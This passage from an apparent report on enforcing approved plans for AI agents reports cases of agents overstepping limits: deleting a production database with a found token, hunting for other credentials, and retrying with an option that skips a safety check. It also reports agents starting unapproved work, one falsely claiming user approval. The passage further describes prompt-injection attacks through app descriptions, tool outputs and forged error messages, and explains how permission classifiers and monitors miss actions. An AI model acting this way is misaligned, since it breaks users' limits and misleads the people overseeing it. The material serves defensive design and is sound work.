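At the end of 2025, the "plan mode" in Claude Code relied mostly on prompts. Ronacher (2025) found in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* that a plan was an ordinary text file with no added structure. Claude Code repeatedly reminded the model that it was in read-only mode but left the file-editing tools available, and the model used one of them to write the plan. When planning ended, the agent read the file back and started work, and Ronacher found no enforcement beyond the reminders.

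According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code now blocks edits to source code until the user approves the plan, except in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. Approval switches the session from plan mode to another permission mode. The user can choose to review each edit or to use auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, screens actions before they run.

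From then on, the agent is bound by the permission mode, any rules the user has written and, in auto mode, the classifier. The model can still read the plan, but approving it does not turn its steps into rules. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for interactive sessions, so for many users the classifier is the main constraint.

In the full-disk case, the classifier would probably stop two of the bad repairs. By default, it blocks sending sensitive data to outside addresses and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. It applies these defaults regardless of what the plan allows. They also cover production migrations, so the classifier could block the move that the engineer approved. And if the agent skips the backup, the classifier can't detect the omission because it only screens actions.

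Enforcement can also have gaps before approval. xAI's *Plan Mode* (2026) describes a programming agent whose edit tools are blocked until the user approves the plan. But the agent can still change files through the command line, and the block does not cover edits by helper agents it starts.

### ACE: a plan that the program enforces

Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, designed a system that enforces the plan itself. It is for assistants that use third-party apps, some of which may be malicious. ACE stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, and it works as follows:

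1. A language model reads the user's request and nothing else. It invents "abstract apps", each with a name, a description and types for its inputs and outputs. For a request to summarise a document, it might invent one app that loads documents and another that summarises text.
2. The model writes the plan as a short program that calls these abstract apps. The language is a restricted version of Python with branches and loops.
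3. The system looks for installed apps that could do the job of each abstract app. It filters them by how similar their descriptions are, then a language model judges each remaining pair separately.
4. If several combinations of apps would work, the system prefers one that needs fewer privileges, such as access to files or the network.
5. Before anything runs, a checker traces where data would go. It would reject a plan that sent financial data to an email app cleared only for personal data. If no combination of apps passes, the system stops with an error.
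6. Each app runs in its own container with only the access it needs. The system treats the app's output purely as data and never shows it to the models that make the plan.

In HTN terms, the abstract apps are like abstract tasks, and choosing installed apps for them is a form of refinement. ACE starts from the user's request, but it could start from a plan that a person has approved instead.

ACE's planner never sees the apps' descriptions or outputs, which blocks two attacks that worked on an earlier system. In both, a user asks for a taxi fare and has two fare apps installed. In one, a malicious app's description contains an instruction to leave out the other app. In the other, an app's output contains a claim that all fare apps are compromised, and the system gives up before it queries the legitimate one.

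Li and colleagues also ran 1,054 tests with malicious instructions hidden in an app's output, and ACE never called an app the attacker wanted it to call. With the best pair of models, ACE completed the user's task in 75.2% of cases. It found the right app 82.1% of the time and ran it successfully in 91.7% of those cases.

ACE's check on data depends on labels that someone has to supply, so it will not detect a leak of unlabelled data. The engineer could enforce the first limit by labelling customer data and clearing only company machines to receive it. The second limit, on touching the old server before the switch, would need a separate rule because it concerns the order of actions rather than the flow of data.

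### SPA: stop at the first failure

ACE is an example of a design pattern that Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) call "plan-then-execute" in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*. The planner writes the whole plan before the agent reads any outside data, and a separate executor carries it out. An instruction hidden in a web page can then corrupt the data passing through the plan, but it cannot add a step.

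They recommend giving the executor only the tools the current step needs. An agent adding up costs with a calculator would then have no way to send an email. The executor can be a simple loop or a complete ReAct agent working on one step. If a ReAct agent carried out the engineer's step 1, it could respond to the full disk in any way that step's tools allowed.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) allows much less freedom. It calls the planner once per request. A program checks the finished plan, then carries it out without adding, removing or reordering steps. If a tool fails, SPA ends the request. It does not repair the plan or tell the planner what went wrong.

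SPA labels every piece of data for confidentiality (*C*) and trustworthiness, or integrity (*I*). Data can flow from a source *s* to a destination *d* only if both of these conditions hold:

```
C(s) ⊑ C(d)    d is cleared for data as confidential as s
I(d) ⊑ I(s)    s is at least as trustworthy as d requires
```

The first condition would keep customer data away from an outside storage service. The second would stop the agent from sending a backup to an address copied from an unknown web page.

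SPA can either give the planner the list of installed tools or, like ACE, have a model invent abstract tools and match them to installed ones later. Girrens and Wang tested both versions on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, chat, travel and banking work. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| | Without data-flow checks | With data-flow checks |
|---|---|---|
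| Planner sees installed tools | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Planner uses abstract tools | 14.1% | 6.7% |

With abstract tools, about 75% of runs failed because the system found no installed tool that fitted. It completed none of the travel tasks. Li and colleagues had far fewer such failures, but they used different tasks and models, so the problem may be less severe elsewhere. (Girrens and Wang used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano.)

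A missing tool is a fairly safe way for an approved plan to fail, because the system finds the problem before anything has run. The system could avoid this failure by accepting looser matches, but it would then sometimes choose a tool that does something the reviewer didn't intend.

When the planner could see the installed tools but the data-flow checks were off, only four of 949 attacks succeeded. Turning the checks on stopped those four but cut the share of completed tasks by nearly half, because ordinary work often involves acting on information from untrusted sources.

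### Why recovery weakens the protection

To choose a good repair, a planner has to know what went wrong, and that information usually comes from outside. An attacker who can alter the backup program's error messages could add to a "disk full" error a false claim that company policy now requires backups to go to an outside address. A planner that never sees the message can't be misled by it, but it also doesn't know that the disk is full.

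Girrens and Wang have another reason for calling the planner only once. If the planner receives the checker's reasons for rejecting a plan, it can keep revising the plan until it passes. Even without an attacker, each new attempt is another chance to produce a plan with a problem that the checks miss.

One compromise is for the executor to report failures to the planner using only a fixed list of codes, such as "disk full", "access denied" or "unknown". A malicious tool could still report the wrong code, but it could not supply an outside address. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a more flexible version, where a second model with no authority reads the untrusted text and passes on only specific facts in a strict format.

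One of Girrens and Wang's experiments suggests that planners can often work from descriptions of earlier results without seeing the results themselves. They split each AgentDojo task into several requests and stored the results of earlier ones. Without data-flow checks, SPA completed 62.5% of tasks when the planner saw only descriptions of those results in later requests, and 65.9% when it could see the results. But the tasks did not test recovery from failures, and diagnosing a fault may take more information than continuing a task.

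### Four responses to a failed step

A program that enforces a plan can respond to a failure in four main ways.

| Response | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The agent takes no further action | The task is unfinished and may be half done |
| Take a branch approved in advance | The reviewer has seen the alternative | Someone has to foresee the failure |
| Replan within checked limits | The new plan passes the program's checks | The checks may miss something the reviewer cares about |
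| Return to the person | Nothing changes until someone has decided | Delay, and some of the reviewer's attention |

Stopping at a failed step keeps the agent from departing from the approved plan, but it doesn't undo the steps already taken. If the agent has paused the company's nightly jobs, they stay paused. SPA also saves results for later requests only after a plan has run successfully, so a plan that stops halfway can have effects without leaving the next planner a record of them.

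An approved branch avoids this for foreseen failures. For example, the engineer could approve "if the backup disk is too small, use the second company disk". In SPA, the plan would have to measure the free space first and branch on the result, because a tool failure ends the request. If another program filled the disk after the measurement, the run would still stop.

A branch also raises a problem of trust. SPA treats every action inside a branch as depending on the data used to choose that branch. If the figure for free space comes from a source labelled untrustworthy and the backup tool requires trustworthy input, the checker rejects the whole plan before it starts. Whoever sets up the system can fix this by labelling the disk monitor as trustworthy, but then an attacker who controls the monitor can choose which branch runs. This gives the attacker only limited power if the engineer has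 approved both branches.

Replanning within limits covers failures that nobody foresaw in detail. The program could lock the four steps and the two limits, and let the planner change anything at a lower level. In some cases, the system could recover without a planner. ACE can match several installed apps to the same abstract app, so a system could keep the alternatives and try the next one if the first fails. Every substitute would have to pass the same checks, and no model would have to read an error message.

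If the plan has a formal method library, an HTN verifier can test whether the new version still refines the approved steps. Otherwise, the program can enforce only the limits that someone has written as rules. A new version that deletes old backups to make room would pass unless a rule covers deletion. The program should also cap the number of attempts, for the reason Girrens and Wang give.

Returning to the person is the only one of the four options that can handle a failure that changes the purpose of the task, such as finding that the database is ten times larger than expected. The program must block the agent until the person answers, and apply the answer only to the revision the person saw.

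These responses work best together. The agent could first try an approved branch, then replan within the limits, then ask the engineer, and stay stopped if no answer comes.

### Checks before, during and after execution

Checks before execution can cover the whole plan and catch missing steps. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend a separate verifier, which may be a person, a program or another model. A verifier that is a model should use a different prompt from the planner or be a different model, so that it is less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes. These checks cannot cover values that don't exist yet, such as the amount of free disk space next Tuesday.

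They also require someone to state the limits precisely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of ways to specify and enforce safe behaviour. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into the planning language PDDL kept the meaning of the original text. If a model turned "customer data must stay on company machines" into a formal rule, the engineer would need to check the rule as well as the plan.

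Checks during execution can use the actual values. Dantas and colleagues found that this kind of monitoring is the most mature, and in one study of household agents it reduced unsafe actions by 65%. But its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a plan.

In a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, a safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes, and in most settings they finished under 5% of their tasks safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues give this finding their lowest certainty rating because it rests on one study. Still, it points to a weakness in any system that only blocks actions, since an agent may respond to a blocked action as it would to any other failed step, by looking for a workaround. A program that enforces an approved plan should therefore count refusals and stop the agent after a few, instead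 of returning an error each time and letting it try again.

Software can check the result of a step after it runs. In the database move, restoring the backup on a test machine would reveal that the export had reported success but produced an empty file. Checking afterward cannot undo a leak, so software has to check where data will go before the step runs.

### Tying an approval to an exact action

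A program can check an action properly and still carry out a different one. He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, describe three ways this can happen. An agent may use a valid approval but change the target, two copies of an agent may use the same approval at once, or an agent may repeat an action because it never received a reply to the first attempt. Their system works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action with its exact target and settings.
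2. A service that the agent cannot alter checks the proposal against the organisation's policy. If it passes, the service issues a signed, single-use permission that names the action, the target, the settings and the expected version of the resource.
3. The agent presents the permission to a gateway, which holds the passwords for the target system. The gateway refuses any request that differs from the permission.
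4. The gateway marks the permission as used in a shared record, checks that the policy has not changed, and sends the request.
5. Ideally, the target makes the change only if the resource is still at the expected version.

The engineer's agent cannot use its permission to export the database to the backup disk to send the data to an outside account. The permission does not cover the second company disk either, because the gateway checks only whether the request matches the approved one, not whether a difference matters. A second attempt at the same export also needs a new permission.

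Asking the engineer for each of these permissions would defeat the purpose of approving an abstract plan. It would be better for the service to follow a policy that issues permissions automatically for actions the plan clearly covers, such as up to three exports to company disks, and refers anything else to the engineer. The approval would then determine which permissions the service can issue, and each permission would authorize one action.

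He and Yu made 6,560 attempts to use 82 permissions, many of them at the same time, and each permission worked exactly once. The tests ran on one computer, and the experiments that carried out actions used a simulated target. In another test, an overly permissive policy allowed a harmful action, and the system carried it out as designed.

Exact permissions also do not prevent harmful combinations of actions. He and Yu describe a service that runs on three servers and needs at least two. Two agents each get permission to take a different server offline. Each approval is reasonable on its own, but together they leave the service with only one server. Preventing this requires the agents to reserve shared capacity, which KedgeFlow does not yet support.

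The gateway also has to control every route to the target. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database with an access token it found in an unrelated file. A gateway would not have stopped the deletion, because a direct request with that token would have bypassed the gateway.

### What the agent should do while it waits

Del Rosario and colleagues recommend that an agent pause for human approval before any critical or irreversible action, such as writing to a live database. Whether a long pause is safe depends on where the agent stops. The engineer's agent can safely wait for hours with a full backup disk if nothing else has started, but a long wait itself causes harm if the nightly jobs are paused or the switch is half done.

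The agent therefore needs a safe holding state, in which it takes no new steps and the unfinished work does no damage. To get there, it sometimes has to take a compensating action, which reverses or offsets an earlier one, such as restarting the nightly jobs or sending users back to the old server. Such actions can be risky. If users have already placed orders on the new server, sending them back could hide those orders.

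For this reason, He and Yu require separate authorisation for a compensating action. But the system stays in the harmful state while the agent waits for it. The engineer can avoid this delay by approving compensating actions along with the plan and stating when they apply, for example "if the switch fails before anyone has placed an order, send everyone back".

The agent may also not know what state the system is in. Suppose it sends the command to switch users, and the connection drops. The switch may have happened, or the command may never have arrived. KedgeFlow records the outcome as unknown, treats the permission as used and does not send the command again. Checking the target may settle the question, but the check has to show that the effect came from that particular attempt. Even evidence that nothing has changed yet is not enough for a safe retry, because a delayed command could still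 arrive. (The current version of KedgeFlow cannot fully recover from crashes.)

Before the engineer answers, the second disk may fill up too, or another team may change the old server. KedgeFlow's permissions expire and can specify the expected version of the resource, so an old approval does not authorise a change to a resource that has since changed. The agent should also recheck the next step's preconditions before it resumes.

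### Silence is not consent

An agent should wait when its request goes unanswered. In early 2026, Cursor, the programming tool involved in the PocketOS incident, did not always do this. In a thread on Cursor's support forum, *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code*, a user of a February version reported that the agent asked questions about a plan, got no answer, built the plan anyway and tried to change the database. A Cursor employee called this a known issue and suggested answering before the time ran out.

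Agents also started work without any timeout. In *Cursor started plan implementation and editing files without leaving Plan mode*, the agent asked whether to add its findings to the plan, and began to build when the user replied "Do it". Staff said this belonged to a known class of bugs. In *AI implementing plans without acceptance*, the agent started work and claimed that the user had told it to implement the plan, but the user had written no such message. Staff confirmed the bug and gave it high priority.

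The timeout took several months to fix. In June 2026, according to *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, staff said they had removed it from recent versions. The user then tested three cases, including one with a half-typed answer, and all three still timed out. Each time, the program reported to the agent that the user had skipped the questions and instructed it to continue.

In a later thread, *Problem with cursor skipping the questions*, skizadi_yahoo reported the same behaviour in a version from late June. Staff replied that they had fixed the underlying cause in the nightly test version and expected to release the fix to everyone within about a week. They said questions would now stay open even if the connection dropped and resumed. No user in the thread confirmed that the fix worked in the general release. It covers only unanswered questions, so it would not stop an agent from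 misreading "Do it" or inventing an instruction.

Claude Code had a similar timer for a while. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* describes how the agent chose its own answer if the user did not answer a question within 60 seconds. According to nocode.tech, the timer did not apply to plan approvals or permission requests. Anthropic later changed the default so that questions wait indefinitely unless the user turns the timer on. Exempting approvals offers limited protection, though, because the answer to a question can also change what the agent does. For example, an agent that asks which disk to use for a backup and then guesses wrong could put customer data in the wrong place.

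These failures show why an approval should be stored outside the model's context. The program should create a record when the person presses the button, attach it to the exact version of the plan on the screen, and check that record before it lets the agent act. A sentence in the conversation saying that the user approved, or skipped the question, should have no effect. KedgeFlow, for example, ignores any approval that the agent supplies. Instructions to the model are a poor substitute for this check. Cursor's staff told skizadi_yahoo that a custom rule could not reliably make the agent wait, because the program itself could lose its waiting state.

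A timer can still be useful if it triggers an action the person has already approved. After an hour without an answer, the engineer's agent could restart the nightly jobs and otherwise stay stopped, if the engineer had agreed to that in the original plan.

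## Do people catch a bad change when asked, and how often should they be asked?

Software can make an agent wait for an answer, but waiting helps only if the person notices a bad change. The simulated user in AuthorizationBench refused every unauthorised action, but real people in one large experiment stopped a clearly dangerous command only about one time in seven. Researchers don't seem to have run a comparable test with revised plans, so estimates for those have to come from studies of single commands, first drafts of plans and finished work.

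### Single commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 39% of plans, but these rates don't show how often they are right. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it ran nothing dangerous.)

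The testers stopped the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding a human reviewer to the classifier would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943.

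Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. People may stop reading after many prompts, or the testers who got through 50 may have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic does not say how many testers each figure is based on.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the sessions for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

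This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Flagged sessions are not typical, so neither figure shows the rate in everyday use. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approved each action by hand may have been doing riskier work.

Anthropic was assessing its own product here and explaining why it would become the default. An outside company, Apollo Research, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and the share that got through fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and moving a customer database is one of those changes.

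The experiment tested single commands, not revised plans, so the engineer might do better or worse than 13.6%. People seem to read plans more carefully than permission prompts, and the engineer has more at stake than a paid tester in someone else's test environment. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while a revision such as "rely on last night's backup" sounds reasonable.

### How the classifier decides, and when it asks a person

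Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the classifier works:

1. Actions that only read or search run without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo them later.
2. Other actions go to a fast filter, unless one of the user's own rules already allows them. The filter answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the filter flags an action, the classifier looks at the same information again, reasons about it and makes the final decision.
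4. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program stops the agent and turns to the user. If the agent is running with no user present, the program ends the run.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. The classifier also treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it.

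Two of the incidents it is meant to prevent began with a failed step. In one, an agent got a login error and started searching configuration files for other access tokens, much as the agent at PocketOS did. In the other, a safety check stopped an agent from releasing software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for its employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

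In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but was wrong about what the user had consented to. For example, one user asked an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The same mistake could happen with an approved plan, because "back it up" could look like consent to any upload that produces a backup.

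According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, the configuration for organisations covered by HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still started with manual approval instead of auto mode in November 2026.

### Plans and finished work

People also miss faults in plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an assistant that wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Each person did six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. Three of the plans had faults. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct the assistant as it worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

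One faulty plan put the two currency exchanges the user wanted into a single step. The assistant performed one action per step, so it always missed an exchange. Although the tutorial had explained that each step should contain only one action, only 11% and 20% of participants in the two groups that could not edit the plan said they distrusted it. In the groups that could edit it, 10% and 13% ended up with a correct result.

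Editing also made good plans worse. On the three tasks that began with a correct plan, average quality fell from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. In one of these tasks, setting an alarm, the share of correct results was 89% to 95% without editing and 75% to 82% with it.

Correcting the assistant during execution helped most with a travel task, where the plan was sound but the assistant often picked the wrong itinerary. Success rose from 3–6% to 22–23%. People may find it easier to spot a wrong choice among concrete options than a fault in a plan's structure, though one task is little evidence for that. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but people's tendency to trust a plausible plan may have changed less.

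Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four oversight strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based ones, but these did not equally improve people's ability to intervene once a problematic action was visible. A good initial plan may therefore prevent some problems without preparing the reviewer to judge a later repair.

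*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewing finished work is also difficult. The study asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made an automatic check fail in two, and had a silent defect that passed the check in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

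Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they are sure would reveal little. Time spent was a better sign. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

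A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came immediately after one with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved only six people, and over the whole study, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one. If the effect is real, though, the agent should show the engineer the whole revised plan as soon as the disk turns out to be full, because the engineer may be less alert after another step has gone well.

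### Showing the change openly

*PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to make changes of plan easier to see when an agent works through a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard. The system shows a proposed revision beside the current plan, with a short summary of the differences. The user can edit the steps, type a correction or mark a spot on a screenshot. If the agent keeps repeating actions while the screen barely changes, the system marks the step as failed and proposes a recovery step.

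PLOVER treats a plan as a list of completed steps, *C*, followed by a list of pending steps, *U*. A revision can change only the pending ones:

```
Before the revision:  (C, U)
After the revision:   (C, U')
```

This rule prevents a problem with Plan-and-Patch, whose repairs often rewrote steps the agent had already carried out. PLOVER also keeps every approved version in a branching history, labelled with the reason for the change. The engineer could use such a history to compare the latest database plan with the first one, not just with the previous one.

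Venkatesan and colleagues tested PLOVER on 38 tasks that an older Claude model had failed. Working alone, PLOVER's agent completed 12 of them. The researchers then reran the other 26 with human guidance, and 23 improved, with 17 succeeding completely and 6 partly. Tasks needed an average of 2.04 interventions, each taking less than half a minute.

The guidance came from the paper's first author, an expert on the system. Venkatesan and colleagues therefore present the result as an upper limit on what guidance can achieve, not as an estimate for typical users. They also did not rerun the 26 tasks without guidance. Some might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, as 12 of the original 38 did when PLOVER's agent tried them alone.

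The test also doesn't show whether people would catch a bad revision. The guide worked on tasks that had already gone wrong, and nobody planted a harmful proposal among the changes. PLOVER shows that a person who knows a plan is failing can often fix it with a few short corrections, but deciding whether a plausible repair is acceptable is a different task.

### A rule for asking

Whether to ask depends on the likely loss as well as on the reviewer. Suppose an agent has revised its plan and can either carry on or ask first. Let *p* be the chance that the change is bad, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches a bad change, *L* the loss if a bad change goes ahead, and *c* the cost of asking, including the reviewer's time and the delay. The expected costs are:

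```
Carry on:   p × L
Ask first:  c + p × (1 − d) × L
```

Asking is better when its expected cost is lower, which simplifies to:

```
p × d × L > c
```

This example uses invented values of *p* = 0.02, *L* = $5,000 and *c* = $5. The values of *d* in the table come from Anthropic's experiment with single commands.

| Chance of catching a bad change (*d*) | Expected loss prevented | Gain after the $5 cost | Expected loss remaining |
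|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 (early in a session) | $17.00 | $12.00 | $83.00 |
| 0.136 (average) | $13.60 | $8.60 | $86.40 |
| 0.05 (after 50 or more prompts) | $5.00 | $0 | $95.00 |

Asking the average reviewer costs $5 and prevents an expected loss of $13.60, but asking one who has already answered 50 prompts only breaks even.

The last column shows that even when asking is clearly worthwhile, more than four-fifths of the expected loss remains. For the worst changes, it is safer to make the action impossible. For example, a program that blocks uploads to outside addresses doesn't depend on the engineer paying attention.

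The rule also helps decide whether a person should review what an automatic check allows. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 commands, and testers caught only 6 of those. With the same invented numbers, asking a person about everything the classifier allows would prevent an expected loss of 0.02 × (6 / 1,053) × $5,000, or about $0.57 per change, far less than the $5 it costs to ask. But this comparison applies only to changes the classifier can judge. The classifier cannot detect that an agent has skipped the backup, so a person might be the only check on that.

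So far, the rule assumes that reviewers never reject or spoil a good change, although participants in the experiment by He and colleagues made good plans worse. If *f* is the chance of this happening and *R* is what it costs, asking pays only when:

```
p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × R
```

If reviewers spoil 1% of good changes at a cost of $500 each (also invented figures), the gain with an average reviewer falls by $4.90, from $8.60 to $3.70.

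*p* is the hardest number to estimate. An agent trained to finish tasks may underestimate it for its own repairs, so a record of how similar revisions turned out is a better guide. New kinds of repair may have no such record, and then someone has to guess. The guess need not be precise if *L* is large. With a possible loss of $500,000, asking an average reviewer is worthwhile once the chance of a bad change exceeds about 1 in 14,000.

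### How often to ask

The rule treats each question separately, but every question may make the reviewer less careful with the next. Suppose a long job produces 60 revisions. Ten are risky, each with a 10% chance of being bad, and 50 are routine, each with a 0.4% chance. The average is still 2%, and *L* and *c* are unchanged. Assume the reviewer catches bad changes at the average rate of 13.6% if the system asks about every revision, and at the early rate of 17% if it asks only about the ten risky ones.

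| | Ask about all 60 | Ask about the 10 risky ones |
|---|---|---|
| Bad changes the reviewer can expect to see | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Expected loss prevented | $816 | $850 |
| Cost of asking | $300 | $50 |
| Gain | $516 | $800 |

In this example, asking one-sixth as often prevents slightly more harm. But the advantage depends on identifying the risky revisions correctly. If the ten revisions the system picked contained only half of the expected bad changes, the gain would fall to $460, and asking about every revision would be better.

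Companies are already moving towards asking people for approval less often. Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Experienced users of Anthropic's agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, so they have not simply stopped supervising it. People who are asked too often may also turn the requests off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, so users can't catch a bad change at those checks.

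*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) calculates where to place checks so that a long task takes the user as little time as possible. If users check only at the end and find a mistake, they have to search through the whole record, and the agent has to redo everything after the first error. If they check every step, they might as well do the work themselves. The best schedule is in between, and depends on how reliable the agent is at each step and how long it takes to check the work, diagnose errors and redo steps.

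In one study, 48 people supervised simulated agents on shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks. Tasks took 13.54% less time with checks during the task than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the checks during the task.

Their model assumes that users always recognise an error when they check. In a preliminary study by the same researchers, eight people did five tasks each and failed to identify an error in 5 of the 40 attempts. The model also counts only time, which assumes that the agent can redo any step. It would be useful for scheduling checks on reversible work, but it can't represent the permanent loss of a backup.

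In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) studied how often an agent should reconsider its own plan. They compared "bold" agents, which never reconsider, with "cautious" agents, which reconsider before every step. According to *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011), bold agents did better when the world changed little, and cautious agents did better when it changed quickly.

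This fits the rule for asking, because in a stable world the plan is probably still good, so *p* is low and most reconsideration is wasted. So the agent should consult the engineer more often if other teams are changing the servers during the move than if the move happens on a quiet weekend.

A person will probably review a plan less carefully the hundredth time than the first, while a program can be just as careful every time. An agent that asked the engineer before every step would be cautious in Kinny and Georgeff's sense, but the engineer could become so inattentive that the questions gave almost no protection. It is better for software to recheck the plan's conditions before every step and involve the engineer only if it finds a problem. In robot experiments by Levihn and colleagues, a few triggers worked as well as constant replanning, which supports this division of labour.

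### What the reviewer needs to see

According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), an approver has to remember the agent's goals, current state, earlier actions and plan, as well as the possible side effects of each decision. The engineer may have approved the database plan hours ago and be busy with something else when a new request for approval arrives, so the request should include this information rather than rely on the engineer's memory.

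For example, if the agent wants to use an outside cloud account after finding the disk full, the request could look like this:

| | What the engineer sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | Step 1: the export needs 200 GB and the backup disk has 35 GB free | The disk monitor |
| What has been done | The agent connected to the backup disk and changed nothing else | The log of the program that carries out actions |
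| What would change | Step 1 would write to an outside account; steps 2 to 4 would stay the same | An automatic comparison with the approved plan |
| Limits affected | **Breaks** "customer data must stay on company machines" | An automatic check of the engineer's limits |
| Alternatives | Use a second company disk, available from 6 p.m.; clear space on the first disk; stop here | The agent, with the disk's availability confirmed by the storage system |

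The agent writes only the list of alternatives. If it wrote the whole request, the engineer would have only the agent's account to check its work against. In the preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, the most common error was a mismatch between what an agent reported doing and what it had done. In one case, the agent reported in its list of actions that it had selected July 4 as a travel date, but the screenshot showed July 9, so a user who read only the list would have approved the wrong date.

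An agent's explanation can also be persuasive without being false. When Anthropic gave its classifier the agent's messages and the tools' results, the classifier became worse at recognising actions that went too far. The experiment tested a model, not people, but a confident explanation of why an outside account is safe could also sway a busy engineer.

Software can help find changes that the agent doesn't mention. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a program that links each of an agent's actions to the request behind it and its result, and keeps a reference to the original record. A language model then searches this material for important decisions the user should check. In one example, an agent's cleanup routine would have deleted saved data the user wanted to keep.

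The researchers tested eight models on 100 real programming sessions, using decisions that users had later objected to. The linked evidence improved most scores, but no model scored above 0.61 on any of the three measures, where 1 is perfect. Such a monitor could add useful warnings to approval requests, but the absence of a warning would be little reassurance.

More information does not always lead to a better decision. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that drawing attention to an agent's steps gave users helpful context but could also make them feel justified in relying too much on the agent. Several of the practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* skipped the agent's reasoning because there was too much of it. The request should therefore show the engineer the broken limit and the proposed change first,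 and keep the full log available.

The engineer also needs more options than "approve" and "cancel". A request with only those two leaves out the second company disk, and an engineer in a hurry might approve the outside account to get the move done. According to the Singapore Consensus, Amazon's Bedrock Agents have a "return of control" option that lets a person change an action's settings or add information before it runs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* adds that a person should be able to pause the agent, revoke its credentials and restore a safe state. If the engineer suspects that the agent has already sent data somewhere, revoking its access is more urgent than choosing a disk.

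A company can use Anthropic's method to measure *d* for its own reviewers. It could occasionally insert a harmless fake revision that breaks a limit and record whether the reviewer notices. Telling reviewers what they missed may help them catch more. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, although practice could explain some of the improvement. Each fake revision does, however, give the reviewer one more question to answer.
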